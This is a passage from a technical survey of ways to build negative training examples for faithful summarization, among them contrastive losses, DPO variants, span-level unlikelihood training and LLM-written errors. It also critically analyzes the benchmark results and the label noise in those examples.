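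Like MFMA, CoFE never makes negatives from data that its models trained on. Wang and colleagues split the training data into five parts and made the negatives for each part with models trained on the other four. This required training five elaborators per dataset, which took 40 hours on one graphics card for XSum. CLIFF, by contrast, has BART summarize the same articles that BART trained on.

CoFE trains one summarizer to write both supported and unsupported summaries, using a code at the start of the document to indicate which kind to write. In training, the negatives count half as much as the references. When the summarizer is used, the code is always set for a supported summary. Switching it to the other setting made the summaries overlap less with the references, so the code has an effect, though less overlap doesn't prove that the summaries contain more errors.

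For the evaluation, three crowd workers judged 100 summaries from each system on each dataset, and a summary counted as faithful if at least two workers found it supported. GigaWord is a collection of news headlines, and WikiHow is a collection of how-to articles. All the systems use BART.

| Method | XSum | GigaWord | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64% | 70% | 87% |
| CLIFF, low-confidence samples | 68% | 73% | 83% |
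| CoFE | 68% | 73% | 84% |
| CoFE plus entailment data | 70% | 74% | 88% |

The differences are too small to establish much. With 100 summaries, a gap of four points can easily arise by chance, and counting individual votes makes the gaps even smaller. On XSum, summaries from ordinary training and from CLIFF each received 192 "supported" votes out of 300, compared with 194 for CoFE. On WikiHow, CLIFF did worse than ordinary training, and so did CoFE unless it also had entailment data.

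### Exchanging the negatives

Wang and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they trained each method on the other's negatives. Without an exchange like this, it is impossible to say whether a method does well because of its data or its loss. The scores are from QuestEval. (They are higher than Cao and Wang's, presumably because of a different version.)

| Training method | Negatives from | XSum | GigaWord | WikiHow |
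|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 45.22 | 43.80 | 35.52 |
| CLIFF | CLIFF | 45.48 | 43.98 | 36.20 |
| CLIFF | CoFE | 45.33 | 44.02 | 36.11 |
| CoFE | CLIFF | 45.23 | 44.09 | 36.22 |
| CoFE | CoFE | 45.54 | 44.16 | 36.32 |

CoFE's training method does better with CoFE's negatives than with CLIFF's on all three datasets. CLIFF's training method does worse with CoFE's negatives on two of the three, although human raters found that CoFE's negatives were more often truly wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the contrastive loss depends on the number of negatives, and CoFE supplies only one per document. They also write that CoFE's method with CLIFF's data improves on CLIFF for XSum, but in their results it scores lower, 45.23 against 45.48.

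No exchange changes a score by more than about 0.3 points. Better negatives may help one training method and not another, so a ranking of negatives under one loss may not hold under another.

### Direct preference optimization

The methods above date from the BART era. Current language models usually get preference training, which uses pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Developers first did this with reinforcement learning, using a separate model to score outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains on the pairs directly.

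For a document *x*, a preferred summary $y^+$ and a rejected summary $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $p_{ref}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable the summary has become. The function σ turns the difference, called the margin, into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β determines how far the model has to move from its starting point to reduce the loss.

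At the start of training, both fractions are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred summary about 150 times more probable and the rejected one about 150 times less probable. The margin is then 1 and the loss is 0.31. A factor of 150 is not extreme, because a summary's probability is the product of dozens of token probabilities.

DPO corrects for words that both summaries share, which unlikelihood training does not. If the summaries are nearly the same, making a shared phrase more or less probable changes the probability of both by a similar factor, so the effect on the loss mostly cancels out. But the loss depends only on the margin between the two summaries, so it can also fall while the preferred summary becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

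*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) first fine-tunes a language model on half of the training data. The fine-tuned model then generates negative summaries for the other half, but with probability α, each token comes instead from the original pretrained model, which has no access to the document. Finally, the fine-tuned model is trained with DPO to prefer the reference summaries over these negatives.

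When α was near 0, the negatives were the model's own samples. Training then lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected summaries, and the model began to repeat itself. High values of α produced negatives so unrelated to the document that the model learned almost nothing from rejecting them. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. A summarizer's own unfiltered output is thus a poor negative for DPO, partly because much of it is correct.

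*SCOPE* includes in its comparison a version of CLIFF that is adapted to newer models and uses refilled relations as negatives. The results below are for Llama-2-7B. AlignScore is the 2023 detector, scored here out of 100, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with the wording of the reference. PubMed consists of medical papers.

| Training | XSum, AlignScore | XSum, ROUGE-L | SAMSum, AlignScore | PubMed, AlignScore |
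|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.25 | 34.92 | 80.66 | 46.89 |
| CLIFF | 57.46 | 35.58 | 81.30 | 45.64 |
| SCOPE | 65.10 | 27.58 | 83.67 | 58.17 |

CLIFF hardly helps here, and results with Mistral-7B are similar. SCOPE gains almost nine points on XSum but loses more than seven in ROUGE-L. Some loss of overlap is welcome because so many XSum references contain unsupported material. But the loss could also mean that the summaries omit important content, which AlignScore doesn't penalize.

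GPT-4's comparisons suggest a smaller advantage. GPT-4 rated SCOPE's XSum summaries more faithful than those from fine-tuning alone in 61.0% of cases and less faithful in 36.3%. For CLIFF, the figures were 50.6% and 37.4%. Human raters judged only descriptions of tables, preferring SCOPE's in 40.0% of cases and those from fine-tuning alone in 15.2%. SCOPE and CLIFF use different negatives and different losses, and no experiment trained either method on the other's negatives, so the results do not show which difference explains SCOPE's advantage over CLIFF.

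The benefit of DPO may also depend on model size. *TrueBrief* uses summaries with deliberately introduced errors as the rejected examples. There, DPO improved faithfulness over fine-tuning alone by 0.04 at 0.5 billion parameters, by 0.02 at 1.5 billion, and not at all at 3 or 7 billion. However, the 7-billion-parameter model already scored 0.96 after fine-tuning, so it had little room to improve on this test.

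### Pairing a draft with its correction

A reference summary and a model's own summary usually differ in style, length and emphasis as well as accuracy, so a model trained to prefer the reference may learn its style instead of accuracy. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* by pairing each faulty draft with a corrected version of the same draft.

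Their summaries explain a hospital stay to the patient, based on a doctor's account of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes a first draft.
2. A detector marks the parts that the doctor's account does not support.
3. The model revises those parts. Detection and revision repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the revised summary to the first draft.

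No human has to write or label anything for training. The best results came from MedCAT, an existing program that matches the medical terms in the two texts. Clinicians, who didn't know which system had written which summary, counted the errors. These are their figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total | Consistency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 4.08 |
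| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 |
| Revision without training | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.13 |
| DPO on drafts and revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.40 |

Preference training cuts the total by about half and needs no detector or revision when the model is in use. Fine-tuning on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubles the total. As on XSum, a likely reason is that these summaries contain facts missing from the source document, because the clinicians had other information about the patient.

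DPO reduced only unsupported material. The number of contradictions stayed at eight, whereas revising with MedCAT at the time of use reduced it to one. The model may have learned a general habit, such as not adding a medication that the doctor doesn't mention. Avoiding contradictions requires checking each statement against the particular document, which training against faulty drafts may not teach as easily. This explanation is a guess, because there are so few errors in total.

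Two smaller models also improved, from 26 errors to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B, according to a single clinician. The experiment shows that a detector can turn a model's real mistakes into useful training pairs. It doesn't show that real mistakes are better than rule-based or invented ones, because it has no control group trained with DPO on those errors.

### Penalizing only the wrong words

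If a judge marks the exact words that are wrong, training can lower the probability of only those words. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* does this with the GPT-4o labels described in the last section. The training set contains 111,897 summaries by four language models, of which 47,678 have at least one marked error. The paper compares three ways of using the labels.

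Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary loss for the marked tokens, so that training lowers their probability instead of raising it. Unlikelihood training uses the formula given earlier, but only for those tokens. In both cases the faithful summaries receive the ordinary loss, and a constant ε sets the weight of the faulty ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \epsilon \sum_{x \in H} \log p(x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\epsilon \sum_{x \in H} \log(1 - p(x))$$

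*H* is the set of marked tokens in a faulty summary, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of a token given the document and the preceding words.

The third method, task vector negation, trains two copies of the model, one on faithful summaries and one on faulty ones. The change that training makes to a copy's weights is its task vector. The method adds part of the first vector to the original model and subtracts part of the second:

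$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{original} + (1 - \epsilon)\,\tau_{faithful} - \epsilon\,\tau_{faulty}$$

The table gives G-Eval scores on SAMSum, the collection of chat conversations. In G-Eval, GPT-4o rates how consistent a summary is with its source. The baseline trains only on the faithful summaries.

| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
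| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Unlikelihood training helps every model here, but it often did harm in Cao and Wang's experiments. Restricting the penalty to the wrong words probably explains much of the difference, though the models and negative summaries also differ.

Gradient ascent worked only with ε at 0.01, and larger values eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text, while unlikelihood training still gave an improvement with ε at 0.7. This is probably because the gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound. Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces that loss by 4.6 times ε. The same change reduces the unlikelihood loss by only about 0.01 times ε, so unlikelihood training stops lowering a token's probability once it is already small.

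GPT-4o both marked the training errors and rated the results, so a model could score well by learning GPT-4o's biases. AlignScore offers a partial check. For Llama-3.1-8B on SAMSum, it rises from 0.900 to 0.918 with unlikelihood training and to 0.928 with task vectors. There was no human evaluation.

Average scores are also a poor guide to individual summaries. For example, in the conversation about the balloon shop, gradient ascent and unlikelihood training both correct the baseline's mistake about the address, but the summary from task vector negation wrongly states that Pam asks Robert to help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

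These errors are real, but most did not come from the model being trained on them. All four models trained on the pooled summaries, and Llama-3.1-8B had written only about 15% of the faulty ones. The project does not compare training on this pool with training on a model's own errors, training on synthetic negatives, or DPO. Its results therefore support marking errors word by word more than they support any particular source of errors.

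### Why a model's own samples go stale

Negative summaries generated by a model contain the mistakes it was making when they were sampled. If training succeeds, the model stops making some of those mistakes, and the old samples become less relevant. Researchers call such data off-policy because it no longer comes from the current version of the model.

Under the DPO loss, a pair changes the model in proportion to 1 − σ(*m*), where *m* is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.05 by the time the margin reaches 3. The pair then has little further effect, and the data contains no examples of any new kind of error the model has started to make.

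The remedy is to collect new samples during training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for preference training in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, using a language model to label the samples. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) later ran a controlled comparison in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They trained a small model, Pythia-1.4B, on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts and their summaries. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote two summaries per post, a separate scoring model chose the better one, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on the pairs. They trained the comparison model for five passes over the pairs from the first round.

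The summaries kept improving with fresh pairs, but with the fixed pairs the gains leveled off early and the summaries got worse after the first pass. The results are averages over five runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the scoring model rewarded general quality, and Kim and colleagues did not measure factual consistency separately.

They also ran a similar experiment on general chat with Llama-3-8B, measuring how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. The rate was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three passes over fixed pairs. With fresh pairs, it was 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. Fresh pairs therefore gave better results only from the second round on.

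Kim and colleagues explain the gap through coverage, which measures how well the model's samples represent the outputs that the ideal model would produce. With fixed samples, coverage stays as it was at the start. With fresh ones, each round improves the model, and the better model produces more useful samples for the next round. If *C* stands for the initial coverage problem (larger is worse) and ε for the acceptable error, the number of pairs required grows roughly as

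$$\text{fixed samples: } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{fresh samples: } C \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

For an error of 0.1, the formulas give 100*C* and 2.3*C*, ignoring constants. The proof assumes a simple class of models and a source of preferences that exactly follows the true ones, so the formulas are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size in practice.

CLIFF, SCOPE, the span-level project and the clinical one each collected negatives in a single round. A second round might improve their results, but it would take more labeling per negative. CLIFF's confidence rule needs no judge, but Cao and Wang tuned its threshold on the errors of an ordinary BART. A summarizer trained repeatedly against names it generated with low confidence might learn to generate wrong names with high confidence, and the rule would then miss them.

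## Asking a language model to write the errors

A summarizer's own samples contain only the mistakes it happens to make. A large language model can write other errors to order, including kinds that are too complicated for an editing rule. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Check that the starting summary is correct.
2. Give the model the summary and its source document.
3. Specify the type of error and how much of the text may change, such as one phrase or five words.
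4. Ask for a plausible wrong version and a one-sentence explanation of the error.
5. Check that the new version is wrong in the way requested and otherwise unchanged.

Step 1 matters because many starting summaries are unusable. *SUMMEDITS* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) had annotators check its starting summaries for factual errors and bad writing, and only 58% passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the summaries for five of the ten kinds of text, and 17.8% of those summaries were inconsistent with the source document.

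The model can make a small edit to the summary, rewrite it more freely with unsupported details, or change the source document so that it no longer supports the summary.

### A worked example

This invented news story has four sentences:

> A burst pipe flooded the basement of Milford library on Monday, and the library closed. Staff carried about 4,000 books upstairs before the water reached them. The council had voted in March to replace the building's old pipes, but work had not begun. Council leader Ana Reyes said the library would reopen within two weeks.

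A correct summary would read, "Milford library closed after a burst pipe flooded its basement. Ana Reyes expects it to reopen within two weeks." The table gives two intrinsic and two extrinsic errors.

| Error | Wrong version | What a detector needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, by rule (date swap) | Ana Reyes expects it to reopen within **March**. | Find the sentence about reopening and compare the dates. The odd wording is also a clue. |
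| Intrinsic, written to order | Milford library closed after a pipe burst **during work to replace its plumbing**. | Connect the flood with the council's plan and recognize that the work had not begun. |
| Extrinsic, by rule (name from another story) | **Daniel Okafor** expects it to reopen within two weeks. | Check whether the name is in the story. |
| Extrinsic, written to order | Ana Reyes expects it to reopen within two weeks, **once engineers have checked the wiring**. | Read all four sentences and notice that none of them mentions wiring. |

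The errors a model writes are harder to catch because they are fluent and fit the topic. FactCC could not have produced the wrong name, since it takes its replacements from the source document. But a model may also make a harmless change. If it changes "expects" to "hopes", few readers would call the summary wrong, yet without step 5 that summary would enter the training set as a negative.

### Small edits to a correct summary

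Laban and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo make many small edits to each correct summary. The annotator who had checked the original then labeled each edited version consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the team discarded the borderline ones. One original summary says that European Commission employees "are now forced to delete TikTok" from their work devices. A consistent edit says the Commission has instructed them to remove it. An inconsistent edit says they are not required to delete it from their work devices but should still remove it from their personal ones.

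The harmless edits are also useful, because they can serve as the consistent examples. GPT-3.5 edited both the consistent and inconsistent versions, inserting an average of 3.6 words in each and deleting 3.7 from the consistent ones and 3.4 from the inconsistent ones. The amount of editing therefore doesn't reveal the label.

The result is a benchmark for testing detectors, though the same procedure could produce training data. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 82.4 on this benchmark, compared with 90.9 for people. When GPT-4 was also given the original summary, it reached 88.9, so much of the difficulty is in finding which words to check.

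GPT-3.5 often made several changes at once, which makes the errors easier to find. Across the models tested, average balanced accuracy rose from 59.2 on summaries with one type of error to 74.1 on those with four. *SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) tried to prevent multiple changes with "executable" edits. The model returns the exact phrase to replace, the replacement and an explanation, and a program then makes the substitution, so the rest of the summary cannot change.

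They compared this with having the model rewrite the whole summary. In both cases, they told the model not to use antonyms or negation and not to swap names, numbers or dates. Two of them then judged whether each edit was small, whether it made the summary wrong, and whether the error was more than a trivial swap or negation. The percentages below are shares of all the edits by that model.

| Writer and method | Small and wrong | Small, wrong and not trivial |
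|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, phrase only | 81.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole summary | 81.3% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus, phrase only | 84.8% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole summary | 88.2% | 31.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase only | 73.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, whole summary | 72.2% | 18.1% |

Replacing a single phrase made many more of the edits interesting with the two stronger models, but not with GPT-3.5. It did not make the edits wrong more often. Even the stronger models often ignored the instructions, and more than a third of their phrase edits were small and wrong but trivial. Some of the improvement may have come from the examples of good errors, which only the phrase prompt referred to.

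For the final benchmark, Thorat and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo filter out edits that changed a date or number or used an antonym or negation. This removes easy errors but not harmless edits, so it may increase the proportion of wrong labels. In the trial, excluding trivial errors, about 12% of the small edits by the two stronger models were not errors. If the filter works as intended and the later edits are similar, label noise in the benchmark could be around that level.

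Some of the published examples are doubtful. One edit, explained as an unsupported escalation, changes Coriolanus from "an enemy to the people and his country" to a traitor. But a tribune calls him a traitor to the people in Shakespeare's banishment scene. More than 20 language models were tested, and all of them missed the same 60 errors. One of these changed a "potential client" on a sales call to a "new client". Another, which is a real error, changed a bill to issue special coins from "during 2009" to "starting in 2009". An edit that no model catches may be very subtle, or it may not be an error.

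The benchmark would also need changes before anyone used it for training. Its 2,121 inconsistent summaries come from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, while its 2,120 consistent ones are GPT-3.5's harmless edits from the older benchmark. A detector could learn to recognize which model wrote a summary instead of checking the facts.

### Rewriting with unsupported additions

*TrueBrief* gives the writer more freedom and uses the results to train a summarizer. It has three modes of inserting errors:

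- In the factual mode, a language model replaces named entities with false values, as described earlier.
- In the paraphrasing mode, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites a sentence and may "enhance" it with relevant details.
- In the standard mode, the model adds five to ten sentences to the text.

The experiments combine the factual and paraphrasing modes. False names or other false entities are first put into a reference summary, and the model then paraphrases one sentence, half of the sentences or all of them.

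The unsupported material comes from the paraphrasing prompt's invitation to add details. The prompt doesn't include a request for errors, and it instructs the model to preserve the sentence's meaning. The model gets only the sentence, so it can't check whether an added detail is in the article. This does little harm to the labels here, because the false entities already make the summary wrong. But the added details may be harmless, and heavy paraphrasing also changes the style, so DPO, the preference training described in the last section, may teach the summarizer to avoid Llama's style instead of its errors. This could explain why heavy rewriting worked worse than mild rewriting.

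*TrueBrief* also tests whether several rejected summaries are better than one. It makes three for each reference, with one sentence, half of the sentences and all of them paraphrased. To compare the losses, let

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

so that *r*(*y*) measures how much more probable summary *y* has become during training. Ordinary DPO compares *r* for the preferred summary $y^+$ with *r* for one rejected summary. The three variants work as follows:

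- Sep-DPO treats the three rejected summaries as three separate pairs, each with the same preferred summary.
- Add-DPO combines them into one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Add} = -\log \sigma\left(r(y^+) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{3} r(y_j^-)\right)$$

- PL-DPO, named after the Plackett–Luce model of rankings, has the preferred summary compete with all three at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PL} = -\log \frac{e^{r(y^+)}}{e^{r(y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{3} e^{r(y_j^-)}}$$

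PL-DPO penalizes most heavily whichever rejected summary has gained the most probability, while Add-DPO gives all three rejected summaries the same weight. Add-DPO is described as averaging over them, but the printed formula divides by four instead of three. As a result, words shared by the preferred and rejected summaries don't cancel out as they do in ordinary DPO, and the model can reduce the loss slightly by making those words more probable in all the summaries.

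The summarizers are Qwen2.5 models, and the tests use their own output, with no inserted errors. GPT-4o breaks each summary into statements, and the faithfulness score is the share of statements that the article supports.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| DPO, one rejected summary | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
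| Sep-DPO | 0.74 | – | – |
| Add-DPO | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| PL-DPO | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The paper concludes that "less is more" and that one rejected summary works best. But the variants differ in the kind of summary they reject as well as the number. The two additional summaries are the heavily paraphrased ones, which did not help in a separate comparison either. Three mildly altered summaries might have done better.

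The gains are also uncertain. A fuller table in the same paper lists the smallest model at 0.75 after fine-tuning, not 0.73, and gives a standard deviation of 0.04 for DPO's 0.77. But a small change in this score can matter. Among human-labeled summaries from RAGTruth, those with errors averaged 0.81 and those without averaged 0.97, so a gain of 0.04 would equal a quarter of the difference.

Some errors remain after training. In a sample summary about Kanye West's settlement with a photographer, the last sentence mentions earlier settlements with "photographers" and a man at a chiropractor's office. The article describes only one settlement with a photographer, the one it is reporting. The summarizer seems to have merged two incidents, which is different from replacing an entity or adding a detail.

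*TrueBrief* does not include a comparison model trained on real errors. Its closest approximation to a rule-based comparison is the experiment described earlier that used only false entities, in which the model scored slightly below one trained without any corrupted summaries.

### Removing the support from the source

Instead of making the summary wrong, a model can change the document. *MiniCheck* (2024) does this to train a small detector for individual sentences, which it calls claims. Its claim-to-document method starts from a human-written claim:

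1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into simple facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim, which gives a consistent example.
4. GPT-4 writes a new version of the document without one of the sentences.
5. GPT-4 checks whether the remaining sentence and the other facts still support the fact in question. If not, the new document and the old claim become an inconsistent example.

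For the claim that Milford library will reopen within two weeks, one of the two sentences might say that the library will reopen when the basement is dry, and the other that drying will take less than two weeks. Without the sentence about drying time, the document no longer supports the claim, though nothing in it is false.

The document-to-claim method uses real articles. GPT-4 summarizes each third of an article in one sentence, and the method splits that sentence into facts. It then deletes the article's sentences one at a time and checks each fact again. If any fact is no longer supported, the shortened text and the summary form a negative. The method also pairs each summary sentence with the other two thirds of the article, which may or may not support it.

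Both methods pair the same claim with documents that support it and documents that don't. This makes it much harder for a detector to guess the label from the claim's wording, as it often can with edited summaries. The method by Alfano and colleagues that contradicts every sentence of an article also changes the source, but it then requires a new summary, while *MiniCheck* keeps the claim unchanged. The drawback is that deleting support mostly produces claims that are unsupported rather than contradicted by the document.

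*MiniCheck* reports results on ten human-labeled datasets. Most of the claims in them come from language models, and none contain inserted errors. Its best detector, with 770 million parameters, averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.7, while GPT-4 reached 75.3. Running the whole test cost $0.24 with the detector and $107 with GPT-4. The detector's training set had only 35,000 examples, 14,000 from the two methods and the rest from ANLI.

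A cleaner test of the model-written data is to train an existing detector further on it. AlignScore, already trained on 4.7 million examples, averaged 70.4. Further training on only the 14,000 model-written examples raised this to 72.7. The score rose from 52.4 to 63.7 on CNN/DM summaries but fell from 71.4 to 70.8 on XSum. This is good evidence that model-written examples can help a detector find naturally occurring errors, although the experiment doesn't compare them with the same amount of rule-based or real errors.

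The training documents average under 200 words, which may limit the detector to short texts. A later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck did no better than guessing on passages of about 16,000 tokens from novels. It passed 98% of the correct summaries and 98% of the wrong ones.

### Inserted errors in novels and bug reports

That result comes from *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of Chinese and English fiction. Three language models rewrote human-written summaries to contain up to three of eight types of error. The types are wrong people or places, wrong numbers, wrong relationships, reversed meanings, wrong events, wrong order, wrong causes and invented events.

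*LongNovel* also includes errors that models made without being asked to. GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o summarized the texts freely, two other models graded the summaries, and a third decided the label. People then revised the test set. Based on the published counts, 156 of the 300 inconsistent test summaries have inserted errors and the other 144 have unprompted ones.

One experiment compares training on only the freely written summaries with training on the full dataset, which also includes the inserted errors and shortened versions of the human-written summaries. The scores are balanced accuracies for Qwen3-8B, and the second column is calculated from the counts.

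| Length of source, in tokens | Share of test negatives with inserted errors | No training | Free summaries only | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 48% | 56.8 | 57.7 | 77.3 |
| 32,000 | 61% | 60.8 | 57.7 | 77.0 |
| 64,000 | 54% | 53.3 | 61.0 | 80.0 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 48.0 | 71.0 | 76.0 |

The paper credits the large improvement to the inserted errors. But the full training set is also nearly three times larger (5,354 examples versus 1,906). More importantly, about half of the test negatives come from the same process as the added training negatives. The gain is smallest at 100,000 tokens, where inserted errors make up the smallest share of the test, as one would expect if training on inserted errors mainly helps detect inserted errors. However, there are only 100 test summaries at that length.

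A detector could also exploit the origins of the summaries, because the unaltered human-written ones are all consistent and the rewritten ones are all inconsistent. A detector that recognized the human-written summaries and rejected everything else would have a balanced accuracy of about 85 without reading any of the novels. Separate scores for the unprompted errors would show how much of the improvement is real.

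All the errors in the bug-report study's main test were prompted. Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, started from Mozilla bug reports with three sections: the steps that reproduce the bug, what happens and what should happen. They had Mistral-7B turn each report into a paragraph, then used the paragraph as the source document and the original report as its correct summary. A language model then added material to one section, removed some or changed the order of the steps, and tried again if the result failed an automatic check.

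Their best detector, built on the 3-billion-parameter Ministral, reached an F1 of 0.89 averaged over summaries with and without errors. With prompting alone, the same model reached at most 0.68. But the detector did much better on some kinds of error than on others:

| Inserted error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.976 |
| Changed order | 0.963 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
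| Removal | 0.831 | 0.383 | 0.525 |

Nirujan and colleagues had earlier labeled 80 real summaries by Llama 3.2. About 48% of the summary segments were incomplete and 12% contained fabricated content. The detector is thus weakest on omissions, the most common real problem. The definition of inconsistency used for most detectors excludes omissions, but they matter to a developer trying to reproduce a bug. The detector's near-perfect score on additions may mean that it checks the source well, or that the inserted sentences are easy to recognize. According to the study, its inserted errors may not match those that models make unprompted.

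The researchers inserted the most errors into the steps because several older language models gave them the lowest attention weights. They took low attention as a sign that a section was prone to errors, but counting the errors in the labeled sample of real summaries would have been a better guide.

### Range, cost and realism

The main advantage of having a language model write the errors is their range. *HALoGEN* (2025) includes a manual check of 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the more capable models in its tests. Wrong entities and wrong predicates (what someone did or what happened) were common, while grammatical errors were rare. Entity swaps can produce many of the wrong entities, but a convincing wrong predicate usually requires rewriting part of the sentence.

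A language model can also write the kinds of errors that current detectors often miss. On *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Reversing two events in a paragraph is an easy request for a language model, but doing it by rule requires something like AMRFact's graph of the sentence's meaning.

The method also works in fields with no labeled summaries. Laban and colleagues covered ten kinds of text, including Shakespeare, US legislation, company earnings calls and podcasts, for about $300 each with human checks. They estimate that ordinary annotation would have cost 20 times as much. Their approach is cheap because the annotator reads a document once and then judges many small edits to the same summary. It is also reliable, with annotator agreement of 0.92 after borderline cases were removed.

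But asking a model for an error does not guarantee a realistic mix of errors. GPT-3.5 changed an entity or phrase in 78% of the inconsistent summaries, used an antonym in 48% and inserted a negation in 18%, often combining several changes. Laban and colleagues note that these shares depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Negations were also the easiest errors to detect, so a model that often inserts them produces a lot of easy training data.

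*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* adds that the mix of real errors differs between domains, so a standard list of error types won't suit them all. The mix also depends on the summarizer. In *HALoGEN*, one 7-billion-parameter model made 11 of the 17 extrinsic errors. Someone training a detector for a stronger model would probably want fewer invented facts and more subtle misreadings of the source. A small labeled sample of that model's summaries could set the proportions, and the language model writing the errors could then produce as many examples of each type as needed.

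This would still leave differences within each type. A model asked to write a wrong cause starts from the right one and tries to produce a convincing alternative. A summarizer that makes the same type of error may have misread a pronoun 20 pages earlier. The deliberate error may be neater and easier to locate.

Using several models to write the errors reduces the risk that a detector learns one model's style. In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that only ChatGPT and GPT-4 could reliably make small edits, while other models tended to write a new summary. Newer models make it more practical to use several, and *LongNovel* uses three. But this variety doesn't help much if the consistent summaries come from a different source. Each model should also make harmless edits of about the same size, so that its style appears under both labels.

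## Checking that negatives are wrong, natural and hard enough

A set of negatives can be bad because some of the summaries are true, because their wording reveals the label, or because their errors are so obvious that a model learns nothing from rejecting them.

### Are they wrong?

Somebody has to check a sample of the negatives against the source documents. In *Falsesum*'s manual check of 200 negatives, 86% of those with the intrinsic code and 81% of those with the extrinsic code were wrong. The rest were not wrong because T5 picked a phrase close in meaning to the deleted one or guessed the missing words correctly.

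If each code accounts for half of the negatives, 83.5% are wrong and 16.5% are mislabeled. A balanced training set of 100,000 examples contains 50,000 negatives, so about 8,250 would be mislabeled. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the real number could be between roughly 5,700 and 10,800.

Noise on this scale also makes held-out scores harder to interpret. Even a perfect detector would disagree with those 8,250 labels, so it would score only about 92% on fresh data made the same way. A detector that scores 97% must have learned something besides consistency, probably how to recognize T5's edits.

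The negatives used to train summarizers can be much noisier. Wang and colleagues had crowd workers judge negatives from CLIFF and CoFE for 100 documents per dataset, using the same majority vote as for the finished summaries. The table compares the results with those for ordinary BART summaries, which were not selected for being wrong.

| Share judged faithful | Ordinary summaries | CLIFF's negatives | CoFE's negatives |
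|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 64% | 60% | 19% |
| GigaWord | 70% | 40% | 34% |
| WikiHow | 87% | 39% | 32% |

On XSum, these judges rated most of CLIFF's negatives as faithful, and the negatives were hardly less faithful than BART's ordinary summaries. CLIFF's confidence rule apparently did almost nothing to pick out unfaithful summaries.

The 60% is probably too high, though. CLIFF's annotators found extrinsic errors in 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries, which leaves at most 41% faithful, while the crowd workers accepted 64%. The crowd workers seem to have been more lenient, and lenient judges overstate the label noise in any set of negatives. CoFE's lead on XSum is too large for leniency to explain, since the same kind of judges rated both sets.

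CLIFF still seems to have made summaries more faithful, at least in its own human evaluation. There are a few possible reasons:

- The contrastive loss uses five negatives per article on XSum, and about two of them contain an error on average even if only 40% are wrong.
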